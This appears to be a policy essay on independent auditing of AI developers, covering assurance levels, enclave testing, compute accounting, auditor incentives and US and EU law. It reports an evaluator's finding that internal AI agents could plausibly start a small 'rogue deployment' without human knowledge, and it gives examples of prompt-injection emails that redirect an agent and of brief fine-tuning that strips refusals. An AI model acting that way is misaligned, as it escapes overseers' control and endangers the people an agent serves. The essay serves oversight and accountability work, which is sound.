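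At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They might report that they reproduced the company's test results and that the company followed its release procedure for this product. They also check that the audited model is the deployed one by comparing statistical patterns in the two. They would catch sloppy practices, basic security failures and cherry-picked test results. They could still miss problems in areas they didn't sample, or a model the company had deliberately hidden.

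Random sampling works well for detecting carelessness. Suppose the developer made 200 release decisions last year, and its staff skipped the required security review in 20 of them. Auditors who check 20 decisions at random have about an 89% chance of finding at least one skipped review. But if a manager removes the 20 unreviewed decisions from the list before the auditors see it, that chance falls to zero.

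### Finding deception

The main difference between the two lower levels and the two higher ones is whether auditors check for deliberate deception. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, they look for mistakes and assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, they also look for deception, so they can't let the company decide what they see.

At AAL-3, auditors may examine any system, process or decision. They might conclude that they could see all major training runs and that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed size. They would detect most concealment and corner-cutting. A company could still fool them by compromising the auditors' monitoring tools, colluding with others or using tampered chips. Brundage and colleagues write that a very skeptical party wouldn't rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

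At AAL-4, auditors assume that a company with ample resources will take any opportunity to cheat. After accounting for attempts at evasion, they might conclude that the company had kept to agreed limits on training models for dangerous tasks. They would detect fairly small hidden training runs and secret systems without safeguards, but could miss a completely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography. Brundage and colleagues compare this level with the verification of arms-control treaties and suggest that the United States and China might need it if they agreed on AI safety standards.

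AAL-2 is probably enough for the hospital, because its supplier is more likely to endanger patients through carelessness than through elaborate fraud. Two rival governments could not assume the same of each other, which may justify the higher cost of AAL-4.

Some checks against deception need no new technology. Auditors can compare public documents with private ones, and companies can protect employees who report wrongdoing. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it, as auditors in other fields do.

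### How far audits have got

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026, given investment in protecting companies' secrets and standardising methods. They judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, but tentatively expected AAL-3 in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. METR is a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. In May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of another Anthropic report, the February risk report. The section covers AI that automates research, and Anthropic shared additional non-public materials for the review.

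The closest thing to an AAL-2 audit is probably METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and described how it used and monitored AI internally. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust. This conclusion depends on the internal models and on how well each company monitors them, so nobody could have reached it by testing the public products.

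The pilot still falls short of AAL-2. The assessment window was one month, the work covered one type of risk, and METR relied partly on what the companies told it. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information. METR mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also admits that the need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement calls, including how hard it resisted redactions. METR stands by its findings but says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

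Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced a more ambitious arrangement, in which a METR team had started to receive access like an employee's. This could be enough access for an AAL-2 audit, but such an audit takes months. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. By late November, no company or auditor appeared to have publicly claimed a completed AAL-2 audit.

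### Giving access without giving away secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit access. An auditor's laptop can be stolen, and an auditor who works for several developers could carry ideas from one to another. Brundage and colleagues suggest methods that other industries already use. Auditors can work at the company's offices or on monitored, company-issued devices. In mergers, "clean teams" study confidential documents but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. A company can also divide its secrets among several auditors. This limits the damage from a leak, but it makes abstraction errors more likely unless a lead auditor sees enough to put the findings together.

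METR's team at Anthropic works much this way. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the team's six members have desks and company equipment, and that even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see their work. Anthropic withholds customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers and the architecture of its models, though it says it generally tries to share architectural details when the stakes justify it. It can't veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly if it considers the redactions excessive. These terms are stronger than those of the spring pilot, but the exclusions would still rule out AAL-3, where auditors may examine anything.

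### Testing inside a secure enclave

If auditors send private test questions through a developer's ordinary interface, the developer can see them and may train its next model on them, accidentally or deliberately. A secure enclave, a protected environment on a computer chip, lets two organisations combine confidential material without showing it to each other.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a small trial that the non-profit OpenMined ran in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AISI. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's confidential models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's confidential tests. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everybody on the same call. Moving the material, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and most of the rest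 was spent agreeing what to run. The trial showed that two organisations could carry out the procedure, but it did not show whether they would trust it with anything valuable.

Google took that step in August 2026. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where Brundage works, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished questions about hazards such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions. The method works like this:

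1. One party starts the enclave, which produces a signed digital fingerprint of the software running in it. The signature depends on a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
2. Both parties compare the fingerprint with that of the software they agreed to use, so that neither sends its secrets to an altered program.
3. The developer loads the model and the auditor loads the questions. The chip encrypts everything in its memory, so even the owner of the computer can't read it.
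4. Once both parties have approved the code, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the parties chose, and shuts down.

Each party may also want to hide some of its own code. The designers therefore let hidden code use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Google's software contained proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI accepted code that it couldn't fully inspect. Google's services also signed and verified the fingerprint, and the test ran in Google's cloud, so AVERI had to trust Google for part of the protection against Google. The paper, most of whose authors work for Google or OpenMined, acknowledges these weaknesses and describes plans to address them.

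Speed is a smaller obstacle. The 2024 trial's organisers put the slowdown from the enclave at under 5%, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that, with the right software and settings, models on newer chips run almost as fast with this protection as without it. Legal agreements and code review cause longer delays. The largest models also need many chips, and the organisers warn that the timing of messages between chips could reveal proprietary information.

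An enclave also doesn't prove that the tested model is the one customers use, because the developer chooses which weights to load. Auditors would still have to compare the two. An enclave can't replace interviews or show whether staff follow the release policy.

### Accounting for computing use

Compute accounting means tracking how a company uses its chips. Reviewers can use it to check the company's statements and look for undisclosed training runs or large-scale use of hidden models. Training a large model takes a lot of computing power, so tracking can help reveal one that the company left off the list it gave to auditors.

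Suppose a developer has 50,000 chips, which provide 36 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. It records 20 million for serving customers, 9 million for training models the auditors know about, 3 million for experiments, and 2 million for idle time and repairs. That leaves 2 million unexplained, equivalent to about 2,800 chips running all month. The cause may be bad bookkeeping or a secret model. Brundage and colleagues consider either one informative, because a company that can't account for its computing power may not fully understand its own activities.

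The totals can balance even when the company is lying. It could record a secret training run as customer use, or rent chips elsewhere without reporting them. Some dangerous changes need very little computing power. If further training on 64 chips for two days were enough to remove a model's refusals, it would use about 3,000 chip-hours, less than 0.01% of the month's total. No auditor would notice those hours among the 2 million that are unexplained.

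For AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues propose logs with cryptographic evidence of where each record came from, including "proof of training", which would let auditors check how a company produced a model. For AAL-4, they add checks on the chips and rewards for employees who report unaccounted computing power. These methods need more research and trials. Developers may also be reluctant to share the records, since Anthropic gives computing and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. At the lower levels, Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors will probably have to trust a company's statements about its computing use.

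## What the law attaches to a certificate

Review requires a developer to open its records, pay for months of work and risk an embarrassing finding. Whether it agrees depends largely on what it gets in return, or what happens if it refuses. A law could require a company to get a certificate before selling its product, order it to undergo audits, protect certified companies in court, or ban training and release without approval. Public buyers and insurers could also insist on a certificate. As of December 2026, most of these consequences were narrow, delayed or only proposed.

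### Access to the European market

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system needs a "conformity assessment" before a company may put it on the EU market. This sounds like an outside examination, but Article 43 lets most providers do it themselves, including those that make AI for hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. Two groups may need a third party:

- Providers of biometric systems, such as remote biometric identification, need a notified body unless they have fully applied the EU's harmonised standards or its own "common specifications".
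- Providers of AI in products that already need outside assessment under other EU laws, such as many medical devices, have the AI requirements checked as part of that assessment.

Under the rule for biometric systems, a provider would have to use a notified body while the standards are unfinished, because it can't yet apply them. Once they are ready, it could choose to assess itself, so progress on standards may reduce the amount of outside review.

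The hospital's agent is probably in neither group. Answering a hospital's email isn't a listed high-risk use, although triaging emergency patients is, and an agent that helped with diagnosis might count as a medical device.

Under Article 42, if a high-risk system holds a cybersecurity certificate from an EU scheme whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that the system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The presumption covers only what the certificate covers, so the provider would have to show separately that the system meets any of those requirements the certificate leaves out. The provider would also have to meet all the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight, before putting the system on the market.

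The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must test them, including with simulated attacks, and protect them with adequate cybersecurity, but the models don't need a certificate.

The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The EU has postponed them by 16 months for the listed uses, to 2 December 2027, and by a year for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028.

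### A duty to be audited in Illinois

Illinois has gone further than the EU in one respect. SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, will require the largest AI developers to hire outside auditors. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, Illinois was the third state to regulate these companies' safety practices, after California and New York, and the first to require independent audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates had wanted the same requirement in the two earlier laws, but it was dropped from both.

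Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an auditor every year. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, though the company can require it to read them on site and can restrict note-taking.

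The auditor mainly checks whether the company has written, published and followed a "frontier AI framework", its own plan for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights, but the Act doesn't set a minimum security level. A company that promises SL4 and reaches only SL3 could therefore get a worse report than one that promises SL2 and achieves it. This weakness, which management-system certificates share, gives companies a reason to promise less.

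The Act's reporting rules also have a security gap. Companies must report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours, but the theft of model weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence agency stole a company's weights, the company might not have to tell the state until someone was injured or killed.

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. A bad report doesn't stop the company from releasing its models. If a company skips the audit or doesn't follow its own framework, the state's attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Members of the public can't sue under the Act.

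A federal law could eventually replace the Illinois audit. The Illinois Act lets a company follow federal rules instead if the state's emergency-management agency finds them equivalent and they include independent audits. One candidate is the Frontier Act, a bill in Congress that would put testing requirements into federal law. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, called for a committee vote on it in September, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

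### Protection in court

Another approach is to reward developers for accepting review. It grew out of a proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their model, a government decides what outcomes it wants, licenses private regulators, and requires companies to buy the services of one of them. The regulators compete to find better ways of achieving those outcomes.

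Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, proposed a voluntary certification scheme in 2025. A government body would license private organisations to write security and safety standards and certify frontier developers against them. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by people who misuse their models. They would lose this protection if they acted recklessly or deceitfully. The government could withdraw a certifier's licence for ignoring violations.

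California considered something similar. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an early version of the bill in which the attorney general would have designated private certifiers for three years at a time. If a certified model or application injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The legislature later removed the presumption.

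Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the signed text, which gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organisations. The law doesn't require any developer to use one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

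Suppose a criminal's email gets version 5.1 of the hospital's agent to send a patient false payment details. The patient loses $20,000 and sues the agent's maker, which holds a certificate stating that one in 1,000 hostile emails succeeded in testing.

- Under the early version of SB 813, the court would start by presuming that the maker had been careful, and the patient would need evidence to overcome that.
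- Under the signed version, the maker could show the court its audit, if the audit followed an identified standard. The patient could use it too, because it proves that the maker knew such an attack could work.
- Ball's shield probably wouldn't protect the maker, which isn't a frontier developer. It might protect the model's supplier if the criminal had used the supplier's model to write the email.

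Developers can't predict how a court will judge a new technology, so they may accept review in exchange for a clear standard and a shield from lawsuits. But the patient might then have nobody to recover the $20,000 from. Fear of lawsuits also gives developers a reason to fix dangers that no standard mentions yet, which matters because attackers keep finding new methods. The signed version of SB 813 keeps that incentive but gives developers little reason to volunteer for review.

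### What California may do next

California's companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of an AI company's compliance with state law must first register, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors can't review their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. Their reports must state what they didn't assess and what access they lacked. This would help a reader like the hospital, but the law doesn't require the company to publish the report.

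To register, an auditor has to supply information such as its methods and a description of its services in up to 500 words, but the law doesn't require the state to test the auditor's competence before listing it. The state can later remove an auditor for violations.

California may soon go further than these laws. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that in September Newsom ordered state agencies to fast-track both and convened four experts, including Hadfield, to recommend changes. The group's recommendations, released on 18 November, would have the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would license auditors and could revoke the licences of those that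 lacked independence or expertise.

If the legislature adopted the recommendations, California would move from a voluntary scheme to a compulsory one that resembles regulatory markets. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Virginia is at an earlier stage, as its legislature has ordered a study of how to license AI auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

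### Permission to train or release a model

The strongest consequence would be a ban on training or releasing a model without approval. US regulators already require approval for new drugs and aircraft. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes such a ban for only the largest AI projects, which would need one approval before large-scale training and another before deployment. Monitoring would continue after deployment, and facilities would also be certified to security levels.

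Facility certificates suit the first approval because reviewers can inspect the building, the networks and the rules on who may copy the weights before training, when there is no finished model to test. A certificate issued at release would come too late to prevent the theft of a partly trained model's weights. A regulator could require SL3 for one project and SL4 for a more dangerous one.

The second approval is harder to justify on test results alone, given the limits of testing, so the regulator would have to decide how much remaining risk to accept.

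*Certified Safe* remains a proposal. From 1 January 2027, Illinois will forbid large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. But the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, not security, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. California's experts recommend letting the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, but this wouldn't require developers to prove anything before release.

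### Procurement and insurance

Government buyers can demand certificates even when no law requires them across the whole market. US federal agencies already generally need their cloud services to go through FedRAMP, a security programme that relies on independent assessors, and US national-security agencies require Common Criteria evaluations for many commercial products. An AI company that sells to these agencies may have to meet the same requirements, but the requirements weren't designed to test whether a model follows hidden instructions.

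California is working on rules specifically for AI. The Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026) says he has directed the state to develop new procurement mechanisms and cybersecurity assessments for generative AI. This instruction does not yet require suppliers to hold a certificate.

AIUC offers insurance for AI agents alongside its certificate, but so far neither the Illinois law nor the two California laws require developers to buy any. Insurers could still influence security through prices. Suppose an insurer expects a 2% chance each year that the hospital's agent will cause a $5 million loss, which is an expected loss of $100,000 a year. If a certificate persuaded the insurer that the risk was half as great, the insurer could cut the premium by about $50,000, enough to pay for a cheap annual review but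 not for months of expert work. The insurer would also need evidence that certified agents cause fewer losses.

### How each consequence changes a developer's choice

| Consequence | Position in December 2026 | Reason to accept review |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the EU market | In law, but delayed, and most providers assess themselves | The company can't sell some systems without it |
| Duty to be audited | In law in Illinois, from 2028 | Refusal brings a fine and bad publicity |
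| Protection in court | California courts may consider an audit; stronger shields are proposals | A certificate might help the company defend a lawsuit |
| Permission to train or release | Proposed | Without approval, the company has no product |
| Procurement | General security rules exist; rules for AI are in development | Some public customers won't buy without it |
| Insurance | Voluntary | Premiums may fall |

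These reasons differ greatly in strength. Suppose a thorough audit costs a large developer $5 million. The fine for skipping its first Illinois audit would be at most $1 million, which alone wouldn't make the audit worthwhile, though the company might still comply to protect its reputation. Under an approval scheme, a developer that expected to earn $5 million a day from a new model would lose $300 million during a 60-day review. It would certainly submit the model, but it would also strongly prefer a quick and lenient reviewer.

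Protection in court is more valuable to developers if they are likely to lose without it. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in the week of the expert group's report, seeking to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, CalMatters reports. If cases like this succeed, developers may want audits as evidence of care even where no law requires them. Legal protection would appeal most to the developers most at risk from lawsuits, who aren't necessarily the most careful.

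Legal compulsion can also change how a company behaves during a review. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a legal requirement, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, worries more that companies will use voluntary tests as a performance to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Both problems are plausible, but the developers with the most to hide can also stay out of a voluntary scheme. A compulsory audit at least covers them, provided that the law sets a standard they can't write themselves.

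## Who pays and oversees the reviewers

The Illinois law bans audit fees that depend on the result, but a developer will still choose its auditor and can choose a different one the next year. Most other plans for outside review share this weakness.

Suppose the maker of the hospital's agent gets quotes of $200,000 from two accredited laboratories. The first tests agents with 1,000 hostile emails, and three of its last four clients had to delay a release to repair what it found. The second uses 200 well-known hostile emails, and all of its clients passed. The maker picks the second laboratory, perhaps believing that it is more efficient. The first laboratory works out why it lost the job and shortens its test. A few years later, though nobody has paid a bribe or lied, both laboratories send only 200 emails, and the hospital may not notice because it sees only the certificates.

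### The rating agencies before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into packages and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. Scholl writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, an opinion piece for the newsletter Transformer, that when an agency's employee thought a package didn't deserve the top grade, the bank went to a more compliant competitor. The government had certified the agencies, but a strict agency would still have lost market share at once. The penalties for lenient agencies came about a decade later and never threatened their survival.

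Research on ratings supports this account. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business to lose. Another study it cites found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt packages more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team, so the agency evidently had people who could do the job well.

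Scholl, an independent policy analyst, expects AI reviewers to enforce the minimum the government requires and compete on speed and cost. He thinks some customers won't mind, because they wouldn't bear all of the potential harm and may see a light review as a sign that the developer concentrates on features. People who buy a building, by contrast, want strict fire rules because they don't want it to burn down. A hospital buying AI would probably prefer a strict reviewer, but a company that uses an agent to send advertisements might not.

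### Licences and reputation

Andrew Freedman, whose proposal Scholl was answering, runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification organisations. The model in Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* resembles Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, except that developers would opt in. Its main safeguard against lenient reviews is that a verification organisation could lose its licence if the products it checks fall short of the government's standards.

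An August 2026 essay in Fortune backs the Frontier Act, a bill in Congress that would license reviewing bodies, and points out that Boeing doesn't decide alone whether its planes are ready to fly. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece from Fathom in the Washington Examiner, compares verification to a crash test of the product, rather than an audit of whether a company kept its word. Testing the product would avoid the flaw in the Illinois law, under which companies largely write the plan that auditors check.

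The threat of losing a licence can be a much stronger deterrent than a fine. Scholl mentions that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid just $745,000. Suppose each review earns the second laboratory $50,000 in profit, and a satisfied client returns for five years. Leniency is then worth $250,000, so a $745,000 fine would deter the laboratory only if it thought it had at least a one-in-three chance of having to pay. If it lost its licence, it would lose every client. Damage to a reputation can have the same effect, as when clients abandoned Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron.

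But Andersen's clients left after the damage was done, and Scholl adds that governments have since avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few would remain. A regulator with only three or four competent AI reviewers would face the same problem. It would also struggle to prove that a reviewer had been lenient, since a careful one can miss an attack too.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, applies the objection to specific plans. The Frontier Act would make the largest developers retain a licensed verifier, and Connecticut has enacted a pilot in which a state department may approve up to five verifiers. In both cases, developers would typically select and pay the organisation that judges them. The essay proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers risk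 their own money on the assessment.

AVERI, the institute where Brundage works, advocates audits. Fortune (2026) reported in January that AVERI's funders included Fathom and AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate. Agreement among the three therefore doesn't amount to three independent opinions, though these ties don't make their arguments wrong.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

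The best evidence on how to fix the incentive comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit from a firm they hired and paid. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year and could decertify firms that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

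Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped some measurements.

They worked with the regulator to try a different system. All 473 eligible plants in two regions took part, and the researchers randomly chose about half for a package of four changes:

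1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds, but not which plants the colleges would visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

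Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, often only just below. The changes cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad firms with good ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the reductions.

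This counts against relying on licences alone, because Gujarat already had certification, rotation and the threat of decertification when 29% of audits were false. It doesn't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money and still take bribes. If plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency stays valuable even when somebody checks some of the readings.

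### What carries over to AI

AI laboratories would face the same temptation as Gujarat's auditors, and would probably respond to the same changes. But repeating a reviewer's work is a less reliable check in AI security, because two honest red teams may find different attacks, while two honest teams measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers. If the second red team finds a vulnerability that the first missed, the first may have been lazy or just unlucky. A scheme could resend the same 1,000 hostile emails to check the reported failure rate, but it would have to judge a team's skill at devising attacks over many reviews.

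If a scheme repeats one review in five, the chance that it repeats at least one fake is 89% for a laboratory that fakes ten reviews, but only 36% for a laboratory that fakes two. A scheme for frontier developers would have few reviews a year, so it should repeat a much larger share of them.

Gujarat's plants also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator punished serious violations. Under the Illinois law, an unfavourable report doesn't stop a release, so truthful auditors might change developers' behaviour less than in Gujarat.

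Scholl objects that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve AI testing. It would end competition for developers' business, but reviewers can also compete on accuracy. In the second year in Gujarat, accurate auditors earned 50% more than the least accurate. An AI scheme could similarly pay more, or assign more work, to reviewers whose findings are confirmed by a second review. It could also reward reviewers who publish new attack methods that others adopt.

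### AIUC and the discipline of insurance

AIUC combines more roles than the rating agencies did. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, by contrast, come from bodies that a separate organization accredits. Under AIUC-1, the vendor also chooses its auditor and which agent to certify, and the standard doesn't define "AI agent".

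AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because their insurance business would lose money if agents they certified caused losses. Rating agencies had no such stake. This argument has some merit, but it is weaker than it seems.

An insurer thought the hospital's agent had a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss. If AIUC tested the agent and estimated the chance at 4%, the expected loss would be $200,000 a year. AIUC could refuse the certificate, or issue it and charge a premium of $250,000. Either choice would protect AIUC, which can use an accurate estimate without sharing it. But the hospital needs to see the estimate too, and only a refusal would warn it of the higher risk.

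AIUC's financial incentive to test carefully also applies only to losses it would pay for. The incentive weakens if a vendor buys the certificate without the insurance, if another insurer carries most of the risk, or if harm to patients exceeds the policy's limit. A buyer could ask AIUC how much of its own money is at stake and whether a weak test result raises the premium or blocks the certificate.

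*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* recommends compulsory insurance, which would deal with some of these problems. Every covered developer would need a policy, and insurers could hire the reviewers themselves. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) argues in a post that insurance reduces harm where people otherwise have too little reason to be careful. For instance, homeowners gain little from protecting their neighbours' houses against fire, but an insurer that covers the whole street gains from protecting them all.

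Cyber insurance is a less encouraging example. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, that market took about 20 years to mature and never developed checks that would have let insurers reduce risk as well as price it. AI insurers can't yet see which models their customers run or whether the claimed controls exist. An insurer also can't lose more than it has, so insurance suits leaks of patient records better than the theft of a frontier model's weights, which could cause far more damage than any insurer could cover.

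### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | How it reduces dependence | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | A fund chooses and pays the reviewer | Threaten to leave, if the fund is voluntary |
| Assignment by a public body | The developer can't shop for a lenient reviewer | Limit what the reviewer sees |
| Limit on income from one client | The reviewer can afford to lose any client | Pick the most lenient reviewer available |
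| Cooling-off period | The reviewer can't move straight to a job with the developer | Offer the job later |
| AEF-1 standard | Readers learn the conditions of the review | Impose poor conditions openly |
| Overseer of auditors | Somebody can investigate, fine and bar reviewers | Choose and pay its own reviewer |

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for pooled funding. Companies would pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that each top company would pay $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and rotate them. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the initial money. Requiring the payments by law would be safer, since a company that dislikes its assessor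 could otherwise stop contributing.

They also warn about assessors who rely on one client, own shares in it or later take a job there. Limiting the share of a reviewer's income that any one client can provide could deal with the first danger. With a 15% limit, each reviewer would need at least seven clients. A laboratory that tests email agents could manage this, but one that examines only frontier developers might not find seven. Cooling-off periods deal with the last danger, and OpenAI's rules for outside assessors include them, according to its 16 November announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Such periods are harder to require in a field where few people have the skills.

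The AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators work. Readers who know that a developer refused access to something can give the evaluators' conclusions less weight, but the standard can't give the evaluators that access.

In 2002, after the Enron scandal, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee financial auditors. The Board, a private non-profit corporation, decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the US securities regulator supported compulsory rotation of auditors, but it did not become law. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

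Pooled funding and public assignment address the cause most directly, because they stop developers from choosing their reviewers. An overseer could run both and repeat a sample of the reviews, which would come close to the Gujarat package. It would also have to set the right scope. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

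### Reviewers who take no money

A reviewer that takes no payment from a developer can still depend on it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week review. Transluce, a non-profit, is one of the four groups that OpenAI invited in November. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides on requests for more access. OpenAI can also request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

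Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a broader review, but it hasn't settled the details with OpenAI. It could lose that chance if it annoys OpenAI, much as a paid laboratory could lose next year's contract. METR has admitted that its need for good relations affected some of its judgements.

The agreement also has safeguards. Transluce controls the text of its report and will say which requests OpenAI declined. It will document its working conditions under AEF-1, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Readers will therefore learn much more about the limits of this review than most certificates disclose about theirs.

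Goodfire, another of the four firms, may end up judging work it has helped with. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings. This work may make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to independent review.

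### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, in their outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

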